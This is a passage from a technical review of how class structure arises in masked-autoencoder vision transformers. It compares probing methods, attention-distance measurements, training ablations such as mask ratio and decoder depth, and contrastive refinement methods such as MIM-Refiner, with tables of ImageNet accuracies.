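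The ViT-Base MAE trails MoCo v3 by 7.3 points when their CLS tokens are compared, but by only 3.5 when the MAE uses selective weights, so about half of the gap comes from how the MAE combines its patches. The gain from selective weights over the CLS token shrinks with model size, from 7 points in ViT-Small to about 1 in ViT-Huge, so the CLS token limits larger encoders less.

Gains are much larger on tasks with few labels or very similar classes. The standard input in this table is the CLS token for the MAE and the mean patch embedding for CAPI:

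| Task | MAE, standard | MAE, selective | CAPI, standard | CAPI, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1% of labels | 39.1 | 48.3 | 52.7 | 74.2 |
| 200 bird species | 45.8 | 65.9 | 25.9 | 79.7 |
| 196 car models | 31.8 | 58.8 | 45.6 | 76.8 |
| Cat and dog breeds | 82.4 | 90.8 | 83.8 | 94.5 |
| 101 dishes | 68.1 | 78.0 | 85.9 | 90.5 |

Two bird species may differ only in the beak or the wing, which appears in just a few patches, so averaging over 196 patches dilutes the difference. The MAE gained less, 0.7 and 4.1 points, on two datasets whose images each have several labels and where more of the image matters. Przewięźlikowski and colleagues mostly used one published checkpoint per method and size, so the exact gains may not hold for other training runs.

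### Which patches carry the class

Selective Aggregation learns its weights from labels. Przewięźlikowski and colleagues also tried weights that need no labels, always on the same frozen ViT-Base MAE:

| Source of the patch weights | Entropy | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MAE's CLS attention, average of all heads | 5.14 | 67.8 |
| MAE's CLS attention, most selective head | 4.77 | 66.3 |
| Attention of the central patch | 4.70 | 65.2 |
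| DINO's CLS attention | 4.89 | 70.9 |
| Learned with labels | 4.80 | 71.6 |

Low-entropy attention doesn't guarantee a high score. The MAE's most selective head concentrates its attention about as much as the learned weights do, but scores 5 points lower because it often selects the wrong patches. DINO's attention, which tends to pick out the main object, achieves 5.1 of the 5.8 points that learned weights gain over equal weights. Neither DINO nor the MAE was trained on labels, so most of this gain doesn't require learning the patch weights from labels.

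The useful patches therefore seem to lie mostly on the object. Wang and Zhang checked this against hand-made outlines of birds. In the MAE, 55.4% of the 20 patches their patch-ordering probe ranked first lay on the bird, compared with 12.6% of random patches. Photographers tend to put birds near the centre, so a probe could score well by always choosing central patches. When positions were sampled as often as the probe chose them, but without regard to the image, 33.3% of the patches lay on the bird. The probe's 22-point lead over this baseline shows that its choices depend on what is in the photograph.

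### Probes with several queries

Selective Aggregation has to use the same patch weights for every feature, such as ears and fur. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* compared it with eleven other ways of pooling patch tokens. Four of the twelve come from earlier work on probing, and the others from tasks such as image retrieval and matching images with captions. The study also proposed efficient probing, which learns M queries instead of one. Query j gives each patch xᵢ a weight aᵢⱼ in the same way and produces yⱼ = Vⱼ Σᵢ aᵢⱼ xᵢ, where Vⱼ is a learned matrix with 768/M rows. The probe concatenates the yⱼ into a 768-dimensional vector for the linear classifier.

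These are results on ImageNet for the ViT-Base MAE:

| Probe | Trained weights | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, CLS token | 0.77 million | 67.7 |
| One query | 0.77 million | 71.7 |
| 12 heads with a key matrix (AIM's probe) | 1.95 million | 75.1 |
| 12 queries | 1.36 million | 75.1 |
| 32 queries | 1.38 million | 75.6 |
| 48 queries, output reduced to 96 numbers | 0.2 million | 70.3 |

The attentive probe in the last row has about a quarter as many weights as the linear probe and is still 2.6 points better, so size alone does not explain the advantage of attentive probes. Probes that contain nearly a whole transformer layer have far more weights, but mostly gain little from them.

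AIM's probe multiplies the patch tokens by a key matrix before comparing them with its queries. This is equivalent to using 12 full-length queries, because each query can absorb its part of the matrix, and the two versions reach the same accuracy. But without the matrices Vⱼ, each query can pool only its own fixed slice of 64 numbers from every token, and accuracy falls from 75.1% to 72.1%. Adding such a matrix to a plain average raises accuracy from 66.7% to 68.0%, but the probe stays linear, so that gain must come from easier training.

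Przewięźlikowski and colleagues found the same pattern. A standard attentive probe with one head scored 71.4%, about the same as Selective Aggregation, while one with 12 heads scored 75.4%. The advantage of the larger probes thus comes mainly from attending to several groups of patches at once. In the study of efficient probing, a probe with eight queries gave more weight to different parts of the object with different queries, such as the beak, tail or feet of a bird. When the weights of one query at a time were replaced with equal weights, accuracy fell most for queries that had put most of their weight inside the object's bounding box.

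Efficient probing also raised the accuracy of other masked models, from 47.4% to 64.6% for a ViT-Small MAE, from 76.0% to 79.3% for ViT-Large, and from 79.0% to 81.7% for BEiT v2, a successor to BEiT with better prediction targets. CAPI gained only 2.1 points, from 81.5% with a linear probe to 83.6%. Przewięźlikowski and colleagues obtained a linear score 5 points lower from CAPI's mean patch embedding, so the two studies probably gave the linear probe different inputs. The size of CAPI's gain is therefore uncertain.

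All these probes rely heavily on labels, but pooling learned on one dataset also helps on another. The MAE's k-NN accuracy on ImageNet rose from 46.1% to 58.2% when efficient probing was trained only on photographs of food, and to 51.7% when it was trained only on cars. Some of this improvement may come from the learned matrices, which can shrink the high-variance dimensions that distort an MAE's distances.

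### Class information by layer 6

The study of efficient probing also compared its probe with a linear probe on four layers of the ViT-Base MAE:

| Layer | Linear probe (%) | Efficient probing (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 45.8 | 69.6 | 23.8 |
| 9 | 64.5 | 75.4 | 10.9 |
| 10 | 66.2 | 75.9 | 9.7 |
| 12 | 67.7 | 75.6 | 7.9 |

Efficient probing halfway through the encoder already does better than a linear probe on the last layer. Its accuracy is flat from layer 9 on, while the linear probe gains another 3 points. The last three layers therefore seem to add almost no class information to the patch tokens as a whole. They make the existing information easier to read from a single vector, which would also explain the clusters in the t-SNE maps from layers 9 and 10 onwards.

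We can't credit all of the 69.6% at layer 6 to pretraining without a control, because a probe that chooses patches and recombines their features can do part of the classification itself. Murphy's network without attention showed how well local evidence alone can work on an easier task. Running the same probe on an untrained encoder, or on the patch vectors before layer 1, would provide a baseline.

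### A patch's own content and what it absorbs

Class information in a patch token can come from the patch's own content (its pixels, its position and whatever the feedforward steps compute from them) or from context that attention has brought in from other tokens. For example, a patch of sky may cluster with other patches from balloon images in a t-SNE map because its token has taken in information about the balloon. But sky is itself evidence for a balloon, so the patch's own content could also explain the clustering.

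Individual patches of an MAE carry a good deal of class information. In *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations*, Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues (2026) classified ImageNet photographs by letting each patch vote according to its nearest neighbours, giving more weight to patches with clearer predictions. The MAE reached 59.3% accuracy, or 60.6% after a correction that suppresses information about position. With the same correction, k-NN on the mean patch embedding reached only 47.8%, so averaging the patches before the comparison loses about 13 points relative to averaging their votes afterwards.

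To find the positional information, Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues split the patch tokens into principal components, the directions of greatest variance, and compared each component's response to real photographs with its response to synthetic noise. In the MAE, the two components whose responses to photographs and noise were most similar encoded left versus right and top versus bottom. DINO had no component nearly as independent of the image. The highest similarity in the MAE stayed high in every layer, so its tokens still carry positional information in the deepest layers. A complete loss of position therefore can't explain why the angles between class subspaces grow, although position could still make up a shrinking share of the tokens.

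It is harder to measure how much of a patch's class information is absorbed from other patches. In the later layers, the MAE's patch tokens attend more to themselves than those of DINO or MoCo v3 do, and they spread the rest of their attention over fewer, though not necessarily closer, patches. This favours a patch's own content, but a little context still enters at every layer and stays in the token's running sum.

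The clearest intervention so far concerns DINOv2. In models like it, some background patches hold information about the whole image instead of their surroundings. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) traced such patches through a 24-layer DINOv2 on 100 photographs. By layer 15, the affected patches directed 40% of their attention to the CLS token. A few layers later, their vectors became unusually long and the CLS token began to attend heavily to them.

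Ma and colleagues then capped the attention that any patch could give to the CLS token. Lower caps weakened the effect more. Blocking this attention entirely reduced the average length of the affected vectors from 523 to 124, and the share of attention they received from the CLS token from 0.29 to 0.12. It also improved object discovery and segmentation without retraining. The patches had therefore absorbed global information, much of it directly from the CLS token, at the expense of local detail.

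Patches in an MAE can also take class information from the CLS token, but they have less to gain because the token is a much weaker summary of the class. They can still absorb class information from one another. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on an MAE, although it would be easy because the encoder accepts any subset of patches. We could encode a patch by itself, then again with the rest of the photograph, and train a probe on each version. The difference in accuracy would estimate how much context contributes. The encoder always saw 49 patches in training, so a single patch is an unusual input, and the test would be worth repeating with a few neighbouring patches.

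### Patches that group within one image

Shin and colleagues found that an MAE's patches group by colour and texture, which might look like the beginning of class structure. To see when the groups form, they split each image's patches into two groups at the end of training, using a graph cut, which separates the patches where their similarities are weakest. They then went back through earlier checkpoints and found that, from the first epochs, patches in the same group were more similar than patches in different groups. This gap widened as training went on. The full pattern of similarities between patches also approached its final form quickly, then changed more slowly.

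These similarities compare patches only within the same image, so they can't show whether patches of the same class are close across images, as class structure requires. Suppose that in one photograph the dog's patches lie near (1, 0) and the grass near (−1, 0), while in another the dog lies near (0, 1) and the grass near (0, −1). Each photograph has two clearly separated groups, but the two dogs' patch vectors are nearly perpendicular, and each dog is about as similar to the other photograph's grass as to its dog.

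Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues found this difference in real models. They used TokenCut, another graph-cut method, to separate the main object from the background within each image. On one standard dataset, the overlap with the true outline was 71.1% for the MAE and 74.3% for DINO. When they labelled patches with categories such as wall, tree and car, using each patch's nearest neighbours in other images, the mean overlap was 11.9% for the MAE and 21.2% for DINO. The MAE is almost as good as DINO at separating an object from its surroundings, but much worse at matching it to similar things in other images.

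The two properties also develop at different times. The variance of the similarities, which Shin and colleagues use to measure grouping, was 0.075 after both 400 and 800 epochs. Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 61.4% to 63.8% over the same period and reached 68.0% by 1,600 epochs.

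## How far attention reaches, and whether it explains class structure

Attention is the only step that moves information between patches, so it might explain how class structure forms. Shrivastava and colleagues propose that the classes separate because an MAE's attention reaches across the whole image from the first layer onwards. They suggest that heavy masking causes this long range, because an encoder that sees only a quarter of the patches can't rely on neighbouring ones. But other studies found many short-range heads in MAEs and similar models, and long-range attention doesn't necessarily pick out anything useful.

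### Mean attention distance

The usual measure of range is the mean attention distance. For one attention head, let aᵢⱼ be the weight that patch i gives to patch j, and dᵢⱼ the distance between their centres in pixels. With N patches,

D = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ

and researchers average D over many images. Suppose a patch gives half its weight to itself, 0.3 to a neighbour 16 pixels away and 0.2 to a patch 160 pixels away. Its distance is 0 + 4.8 + 32 = 36.8 pixels, so a single distant patch with a fifth of the weight accounts for most of the result.

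To interpret D, we need to know its value for attention without any preference. If every patch attends equally to all 196 patches, D is the average distance between two patches of the grid. Two patches chosen at random are k columns apart with probability w(k)/196, where w(0) = 14 and w(k) = 2(14 − k) for k from 1 to 13. The same holds for rows. With 16-pixel patches,

D = (16/196²) · Σₐ Σ_b w(a) w(b) √(a² + b²) ≈ 116.5 pixels

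Excluding each patch's zero distance to itself raises this to 117.1, so the uniform baseline is about 117 pixels, just over half the image's width.

The same grid gives values for other simple patterns:

| What every patch attends to | Mean distance (pixels) | Entropy | Same weights for every patch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only itself | 0 | 0 | No |
| The patches beside, above and below it | 16 | 1.3 | No |
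| Only one patch at the centre | 86 | 0 | Yes |
| All patches equally | 117 | 5.3 | Yes |

A head that attends only to the central patch and one that attends equally to all patches both have mean attention distances that look global, even though the first is as selective as possible and the second isn't selective at all. Mean distance can identify a local head, but it can't show whether a global head is selective.

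### Conflicting measurements

Shrivastava and colleagues measured the attention distance of every head in a ViT-Base MAE, using 100 unmasked images from ten ImageNet classes. The distances were about 80 to 120 pixels across all heads and layers. They exceeded 110–120 pixels on 100 images from SAM, a dataset for training segmentation models. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that the MAE is unusual because it attends globally from the first layer, whereas the early layers of a standard ViT focus on local patterns.

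Walmer and colleagues ran the released ViT-Base MAE on 5,000 ImageNet images and found a mixture of local and global attention heads. In all six encoders they compared, the average attention distance started high and fell around layers 3 to 6. The distance rose again in DINO, MoCo v3, CLIP and the label-trained classifier, whose last layers had only global heads. In MAE and BEiT it stayed lower, and the later layers still had heads with a variety of ranges. The larger MAEs also had lower distances in their later layers.

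Walmer and colleagues also shifted each attention map to put the attending patch at the centre, then averaged the maps. Some heads attended almost entirely to the patch's own position. Others, called offset heads here, attended to a point a fixed step away, for example just above the patch. All the encoders had offset heads, and in MAE and BEiT they occurred in deeper layers too. A head with an offset of one patch has a mean attention distance of about 16 pixels, far below the range Shrivastava and colleagues report for every head.

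Other masked models show a similar mixture. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (Xie, Geng and colleagues, 2022) found both local and global heads in every layer of a ViT-Base SimMIM, with a slightly shorter average attention distance in deeper layers. Heads in the same layer also attended to different patches, whereas in MoCo v3 and a supervised ViT this diversity almost disappeared in the last three layers. *SemanticMIM* (2024) describes BEiT's attention as growing more local with depth and MoCo v3's as growing more global.

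Park and colleagues found a much longer attention range in MoCo v3 than in SimMIM, especially in the later layers. In a wider comparison, MAE and BEiT also had shorter ranges than the joint-embedding models. Przewięźlikowski and colleagues did not measure distance, but they found that patches in an MAE give extra attention weight to themselves. Attention from a patch to itself covers zero distance, so this result also fits a shorter range.

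### Which differences in method matter

| Study | Images | Measure | Reported per | Main masked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrivastava and colleagues | 100 | Distance in pixels | Head | MAE |
| Walmer and colleagues | 5,000 | Distance as a share of image width | Head and layer | MAE, BEiT |
| Park and colleagues | ImageNet validation set | Distance | Layer | SimMIM |
| Przewięźlikowski and colleagues | 50,000 | Weight on itself, entropy | Layer | MAE |

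Part of the conflict is only a difference in wording, because Park and colleagues call masked models local relative to contrastive ones. If the average attention distance in a layer were 90 pixels for an MAE and 115 for MoCo v3, both could count as global, and the MAE would still be more local. The difference in models also matters, since Park and colleagues' main results are for SimMIM.

The disagreement with Walmer and colleagues is harder to resolve, because they studied an MAE of the same size and also reported individual heads. Units can't explain it, because 80–120 pixels is about 0.36–0.54 on their scale, and a local head is local in either unit. Averaging over heads can hide local ones, but Shrivastava and colleagues plotted each head separately, so averaging can't explain the disagreement either. The number of images is an unlikely cause, because the local heads are clear even in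 averages over 5,000 images.

Both studies used complete images, so masking is not the cause. Masking would also make little difference to the distances. With 49 random patches visible, uniform attention gives an average distance of about 115 pixels. Away from the image's edges, a head that attends only to the nearest other visible patch would have an average distance of about 19 pixels, compared with 16 in a complete image.

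These numbers also weaken the proposed link between masking and long-range attention. When 75% of the patches are masked at random, about 68% of patches away from the edges still have a visible neighbour beside, above or below them, and 90% have one if diagonals count. Heavy random masking therefore leaves the encoder plenty of local context. Xie and colleagues varied the masking ratio and the size of the masked patches in SimMIM with a Swin Transformer, another kind of vision transformer. Attention distance was small when hidden pixels were on average 10 to 20 pixels from the nearest visible one, so harder masking doesn't simply lengthen attention.

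One possible explanation is the order of the patches. He and colleagues' implementation of MAE masks an image by shuffling its patches at random and dropping the end of the list. With a masking ratio of zero it drops nothing, but the patches are still shuffled. If a script then assigns positions in reading order, the distances between different patches become random and average 117 pixels, while a patch's distance to itself is still zero. A head that gives a share s of its weight to the attending patch itself would then score

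D ≈ (1 − s) · 117

whatever else it attends to. For any s up to 0.3, this lies between 82 and 117 pixels, close to the range that Shrivastava and colleagues report for ImageNet. They don't say whether they restored the order, so this is only a conjecture, but it is easy to check.

They took their plot for the standard ViT from the paper that introduced the architecture, so an error in their script would look like a difference between the two models. Running a standard ViT through the same script would show whether its local heads still appear local.

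### Range in untrained networks

Even if the 80–120 pixel figure is correct, an untrained network might give a similar one. Random initial weights usually produce similar attention scores, which softmax turns into nearly equal attention weights. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified one-layer model in which attention starts out exactly uniform.

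Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers*, compared a pretrained MAE with a randomly initialised network. Their encoder, a ViT-Tiny with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, was pretrained for 400 epochs. Its attention distance and entropy were lower than the random network's, so pretraining made attention more local and more concentrated. *An Experimental Study on Exploring Strong Lightweight Vision Transformers* (2024) reports the same effect. The result may not carry over fully to ViT-Base, but it shows why a long attention range should be compared with an untrained baseline, which Shrivastava and colleagues don't report.

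Huang and colleagues also point out that attention distance can be long when different patches attend to different distant areas, which doesn't necessarily combine information about the whole image. They instead list the coordinates of the patches that each patch attends to most, then average the distance between these lists over all pairs of patches. This score is low when all patches attend to the same region. In the last layer, it was higher for MAE than for MoCo v3, DINO and a supervised ViT.

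Park and colleagues measured something similar with normalised mutual information,

NMI = I(q, k) / √(H(q) H(k))

where q is the attending patch, k the attended patch, I their mutual information and H the entropy of each. The result is 0 if attention is uniform and 1 if every patch attends only to itself. It was higher in MAE, BEiT and SimMIM than in the contrastive models, whose patches tended to share one attention map in the later layers. An MAE with nearly uniform attention between patches would score close to 0. NMI doesn't use positions either, so a mistake in the order of the patches can't affect it.

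Unlike the patch tokens, the CLS token attends almost uniformly. Mean attention distance usually excludes it because it has no position in the image.

### Moving images apart without separating classes

The effect of attention on class structure depends on what it adds to the tokens. A head gives patch i the weighted sum

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where vⱼ is a vector computed from patch j. If the weights are the same for every attending patch, all patches of an image receive the same vector, c. The distances between these patches don't change, and the image as a whole moves by c.

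Park and colleagues observed roughly this in MoCo v3, where attention moved the tokens of an image in nearly the same direction and the centres of different images apart. By contrast, SimMIM's attention changed each token differently and increased the distances between tokens of the same image.

They then used singular values to compare these effects over the ImageNet validation set. They computed the token spectrum by applying the SVD to each image's patch tokens and averaging the results across images. They computed the image spectrum by applying it to the mean patch embeddings, one per image. At each depth, they compared lower-ranked singular values, such as the 64th and 128th, with the largest on a logarithmic scale. Token length therefore doesn't affect this comparison, though it does affect the growing singular values in the class-subspace study.

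In MoCo v3, the image spectrum rose strongly with depth, while the token spectrum hardly rose and sometimes fell. In SimMIM, the image spectrum hardly changed, while the token spectrum rose until the last few layers and then fell. Contrastive training thus spreads images over more directions, while masked training spreads the patches within an image over more directions. These results include SimMIM but not MAE, whose separate decoder could change the decline in the last few layers.

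A t-SNE map of 3,528 last-layer tokens from 18 images in three classes showed the same contrast. MoCo v3's tokens formed a compact cluster for each image, while SimMIM's tokens from different images were mixed together.

Attention can move images apart without separating their classes. Suppose two dog photographs and two cat photographs all have a mean patch embedding of (0, 0). If attention adds (3, 0) to both dogs and (−3, 0) to both cats, the classes separate. If it adds (3, 0) to one dog and one cat, and (−3, 0) to the other two, the classes overlap completely. Both cases produce the same four points, so the image spectrum is identical. The attention range could also be the same, because it doesn't depend on the content of the vectors vⱼ.

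Uniform attention limits that content further, because the vector c is then a linear function of the average of the normalised patch tokens and can't contain class information that this average lacks. Uniform attention can still pass the average to every patch, where the feedforward step can process it. Long-range attention may therefore help explain how class information spreads to individual patches, but not how the encoder comes to represent the class.

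### Range and the depth at which classes separate

Shrivastava and colleagues found that attention reaches a similar distance in every layer, but their class clusters appear only around layers 9 and 10. A constant range can't by itself explain why the clusters appear there. The effects of repeated exchanges between patches could build up over several layers, but class structure would then also depend on what each layer computes from the exchanged information.

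Comparisons between training methods give some evidence that attention range affects class structure. DINO and MoCo v3 have longer-range attention in their late layers than MAE, and they separate classes better. Park and colleagues also found that restricting MoCo v3's attention to nearby patches lowered its linear-probe accuracy. But the training methods differ in many other ways. The MAE's classes also continue to separate in late layers that still contain local heads, so class structure doesn't require every head to attend globally.

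Attending to the right object isn't enough to produce class structure either. Walmer and colleagues compared the CLS token's attention with human-drawn object outlines, using the best head in each layer. The overlap levelled off around layers 3 to 6 in all the encoders, and the MAE's best heads did about as well as DINO's. Yet the MAE's CLS tokens keep separating classes further until layer 12, where they still separate them far less well than DINO's. Using the outlines to choose the best head probably overstates how well the MAE attends to objects, because its other heads may select less useful patches.

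The evidence supports a modest role for attention. It brings context into the patch tokens over both short and long distances, and an MAE's patches differ in where they attend. None of these measurements shows that long-range attention causes the classes to separate. To test whether it matters which patches a layer attends to, one could replace its learned attention weights with uniform ones and measure class structure in later layers. Limiting attention to nearby patches in the same MAE would test the effect of range.

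## Experiments that change the input, the training or the weights

When Park and colleagues restricted MoCo v3's attention to nearby patches, linear-probe accuracy fell, but accuracy after fine-tuning rose. Both effects grew as the neighbourhood shrank. The results might differ for an MAE, since its loss never compares whole images.

This result shows that the scores can be misleading, because the same change can make classes harder to read from the frozen encoder while making the encoder a better starting point for fine-tuning.

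### Mask ratio and decoder depth

Linear-probe and fine-tuning accuracy can also respond differently to the same change in an MAE's training. He and colleagues retrained a ViT-Large for 800 epochs under many settings, changing one at a time. As they raised the mask ratio to 75%, linear-probe accuracy rose from 54.6% to 73.5%. Fine-tuning accuracy depended much less on the ratio, and ratios from 40% to 80% all worked well.

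Low mask ratios gave the worst linear scores, even though they make the training images more like the complete images the encoder gets at test time. A mismatch between training and testing therefore can't explain why scores climb with the mask ratio. The usual explanation is that heavy masking makes the task harder, but a higher ratio also gives the decoder more patches to predict in each image.

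The other settings had these effects on ImageNet accuracy, in per cent:

| Setting | Linear probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Default: 8 decoder layers, 75% of patches hidden at random | 73.5 | 84.9 |
| 1 decoder layer | 65.5 | 84.8 |
| 2 decoder layers | 70.0 | 84.9 |
| 4 decoder layers | 71.9 | 84.9 |
| 12 decoder layers | 73.3 | 84.4 |
| Mask tokens in the encoder | 59.6 | 84.2 |
| Discrete codes as the target, not pixels | 71.6 | 85.3 |
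| Large blocks hidden, 50% of the image | 72.3 | 83.9 |
| Large blocks hidden, 75% of the image | 63.9 | 82.8 |
| No random cropping or flipping | 65.7 | 84.0 |

Changing decoder depth shows the clearest difference between linear-probe and fine-tuning scores. Using a single decoder layer lowers the linear-probe score by 8 points and the fine-tuning score by 0.1. He and colleagues point out that with a shallow decoder, the last encoder layers have to do part of the reconstruction, but fine-tuning can adapt them to a new task.

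A ViT-Large trained on labels alone already reaches 82.5%, and pretraining with the default settings adds only 2.4 points, so fine-tuning accuracy has little room to vary. A shallow decoder removes almost none of this gain, but hiding large blocks at a ratio of 75% removes 2.1 points of it. Some changes therefore damage what the encoder learns, while others mainly affect how easily a linear probe can read it.

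### Larger blocks and more class tokens

Yang and colleagues revisited these choices in December 2025 while developing Pixio, their enlarged MAE. They trained ViT-Huge encoders on ImageNet-21K and hid patches in small square groups. With a decoder of width 512 and one class token, k-NN accuracy on ImageNet-1K was, in per cent:

| Decoder layers | Share hidden | Single patches | 2×2 groups | 4×4 groups |
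|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75% | 35.3 | 54.3 | 43.3 |
| 8 | 62.5% | 32.6 | 49.5 | 53.2 |
| 32 | 75% | 55.8 | 63.3 | 63.5 |
| 32 | 62.5% | 52.2 | 62.8 | 52.8 |

Groups of 2×2 patches beat single patches in every row. Blocks did poorly in the 2021 experiments, but those blocks were large areas of the image. Yang and colleagues also got poor results with 8×8 groups, and suggest that the content of such large gaps becomes unpredictable.

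The gains from larger groups and from a deeper decoder overlap. At a masking ratio of 75%, 2×2 groups alone add 19 points and a 32-layer decoder alone adds 20.5, but together they add 28. Both changes may reduce the same problem, which is that an encoder can lower its loss with local detail that does little to separate classes.

With 8 decoder layers and 75% of patches hidden, going from 2×2 to 4×4 groups lowers k-NN accuracy by 11 points but raises the segmentation score of a linear classifier on the patches (mIoU on the ADE20K dataset) from 41.8 to 42.7. The k-NN probe uses the class token, so the token may have changed more than the patches did.

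Adding class tokens had a similar effect. With 2×2 groups and a 32-layer decoder, going from one class token to four raised k-NN accuracy from 63.3% to 75.1%, while the segmentation score rose only from 44.5 to 44.8. The k-NN probe used the average of the four tokens. Eight or sixteen tokens did no better than four. When Yang and colleagues kept the four tokens out of the decoder, accuracy was 68.9%, so over 6 points of the score depended on giving them to the decoder. With a narrower decoder, the gain from four tokens was 8 points instead of 12, so the size of the gain depends on the rest of the design.

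The choice of training images matters about as much as the architecture. Each of these ViT-Huge encoders used the deeper decoder, 2×2 groups and four class tokens, and saw five billion samples:

| Training images | k-NN accuracy (%) | Segmentation (mIoU) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, 1.3 million | 77.2 | 42.9 | 0.395 |
| ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 75.2 | 44.8 | 0.360 |
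| YFCC, 99 million | 59.2 | 44.6 | 0.345 |
| Web images, unfiltered, 2 billion | 54.2 | 44.7 | 0.351 |
| Web images, filtered, 2 billion | 59.5 | 46.8 | 0.321 |

The new encoder's 77.2% is well above the original ViT-Huge MAE's 55.0% at its last layer and about 62% at its best layer. Pixel prediction can evidently produce strong class neighbourhoods without a loss that compares images. The new encoder was also trained on more samples, so its design doesn't explain the whole improvement.

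The same design loses almost 18 points on the ImageNet-1K test when it trains on filtered web images, even though it gets better at segmentation and at estimating distance. People collected ImageNet-1K's photographs to illustrate particular classes. An MAE never sees the labels but still benefits from that selection, so training "without labels" does not remove all human influence on which classes it learns.

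Training data also complicates the comparison between Pixio and DINOv3, a recent joint-embedding model. DINOv3 scores higher with a linear probe on ImageNet, but ImageNet-1K photographs make up about 10% of its training data, counting repetitions. Yang and colleagues didn't deliberately include any in Pixio's. On frozen features, a 631-million-parameter Pixio has a lower depth error than an 841-million-parameter DINOv3 (0.268 against 0.320) and nearly the same linear segmentation score (50.2 against 50.3). This Pixio was trained to match the features of the 5-billion-parameter one, so its scores result only indirectly from pixel prediction.

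### Adding a contrastive loss

Pixio keeps the pixel loss and changes what surrounds it. Park and colleagues changed the loss itself, training a ViT-Base on a weighted sum of the SimMIM and MoCo v3 objectives:

L = (1 − λ) · L_masked + λ · L_contrastive

With λ = 0 this is SimMIM, and with λ = 1 it is MoCo v3. On ImageNet, mixtures beat both parents under the linear probe and after fine-tuning. The advantage held on two other tasks:

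| Training loss | Plant and animal species (accuracy, %) | Segmentation (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|
| SimMIM (λ = 0) | 62.1 | 35.4 |
| Mixture (λ = 0.2) | 68.8 | 42.2 |
| MoCo v3 (λ = 1) | 66.2 | 39.7 |

With the mixture at λ = 0.2, attention in the early layers depends on which patch is attending, as in SimMIM, while in the late layers most patches share one attention map, as in MoCo v3. The early layers also amplify high spatial frequencies, and the late layers reduce them. The contrastive term therefore seems to act mainly on the late layers, which would otherwise serve as a decoder in SimMIM.

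An MAE has a separate decoder, so it might gain less from the mixture than SimMIM does. All three models trained for only 100 epochs, and longer training could change the differences between them.

### Retraining the last layers without labels

MIM-Refiner applies the two objectives one after the other. Alkin and colleagues start from a trained MAE, whose class structure peaks before the last layer if the encoder is large. They attach small networks called heads to the CLS token at each of the last 8 layers (12 in ViT-Huge) and give every head a contrastive loss. They first train the heads with the encoder frozen, then train the heads and encoder together for 30 epochs on ImageNet-1K, with smaller learning rates for earlier layers.

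For image i, the loss at one head is

Lᵢ = −log [ exp(n·zᵢ/τ) / ( exp(n·zᵢ/τ) + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ·zᵢ/τ) ) ]

Here zᵢ is the head's output for the image, scaled to length 1, and n is the most similar output in a queue from recent batches. The sum runs over the other images in the batch, and τ is a constant, 0.2 for ViT-Large. Suppose the similarity to n is 0.9 and the batch has two other images, with similarities of 0.5 and 0.1. The fraction is 90.0 / (90.0 + 12.2 + 1.6) ≈ 0.87, and the loss is about 0.14. Training lowers the loss by moving zᵢ towards n and away from the outputs for the other images.

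The formula uses no labels, but neighbours often share a class, so pulling neighbours together tends to pull members of the same class together. This effect can reinforce itself, because better neighbours give better targets.

The improvement is large, as these ImageNet accuracies (in per cent) show:

| MAE encoder | k-NN, before → after | Linear probe, before → after | Fine-tuning, before → after |
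|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 51.1 → 76.6 | | |
| ViT-Large | 60.6 → 81.5 | 77.5 → 82.8 | 85.7 → 85.6 |
| ViT-Huge | 58.1 → 82.3 | 78.2 → 83.7 | 86.7 → 86.9 |

In ViT-Large, the gap between the linear probe and k-NN shrinks from 17 points to about 1. Clusters from k-means match the classes for 61.8% of images, up from 18.5%, and the silhouette score rises from −0.059 to 0.214. Images of the same class now form groups in the layer's full space. Fine-tuning accuracy barely changes, so a better-organised last layer helps little when fine-tuning can use all the labels to reorganise it.

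### Revealed or created?

Thirty epochs is short for this kind of training, so MIM-Refiner may have merely uncovered class structure that was already there. One workable rule for testing this is to count class structure as revealed up to the accuracy that the best probe could already reach on the frozen original, and as created by training beyond that.

For the ViT-Large MAE, an attentive probe with several queries gives the best frozen-encoder result so far, 79.3%. By this rule, nearly 19 of the 21 points that k-NN gains could be revelation, since an attentive probe could already extract that much from the original encoder. The remaining 2 points, and the 3.5 points by which the new linear probe beats the old attentive one, look like creation. This boundary isn't firm, because a better probe might have extracted more from the original encoder, and an attentive probe uses labels to do some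 of the classification itself.

Three ablations by Alkin and colleagues help to locate the change. The first two used data2vec 2.0 encoders instead of MAEs.

- **Frozen early layers:** With the first 12 of 24 layers frozen, k-NN accuracy was 80.6%, against 81.0% with none frozen. The early features were therefore good enough as they stood.
- **No colour changes or blur:** Contrastive training usually alters the colours of an image so that the encoder learns to ignore them. Leaving this out lowered k-NN accuracy by only half a point, so the gain doesn't come mainly from learning to ignore colour.
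- **Copied layers:** In an MAE, they overwrote every layer after the best one with a copy of it, set so that the copies added nothing at first. Training with one head at the end then gave 81.5% for ViT-Large, the same as the full method, and 81.8% instead of 82.3% for ViT-Huge.

The results with copied layers show that this training depends little on what the original late layers learned. That fits the view that those layers prepare for pixel reconstruction, as does the worse reconstruction loss measured at the late layers after refinement. But deleting the last layers brought little success, so the class representation at the peak layer is still incomplete. Its k-NN accuracy in the original ViT-Large is only about 61%. It needs further processing by later layers, and twelve trainable layers have a lot of capacity for that.

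A control run with the same short training from random weights would narrow this down. If it gave a k-NN accuracy of, say, 40%, the other 40 points or so would depend on what the MAE had learned, whether or not a probe could have detected it in the MAE.

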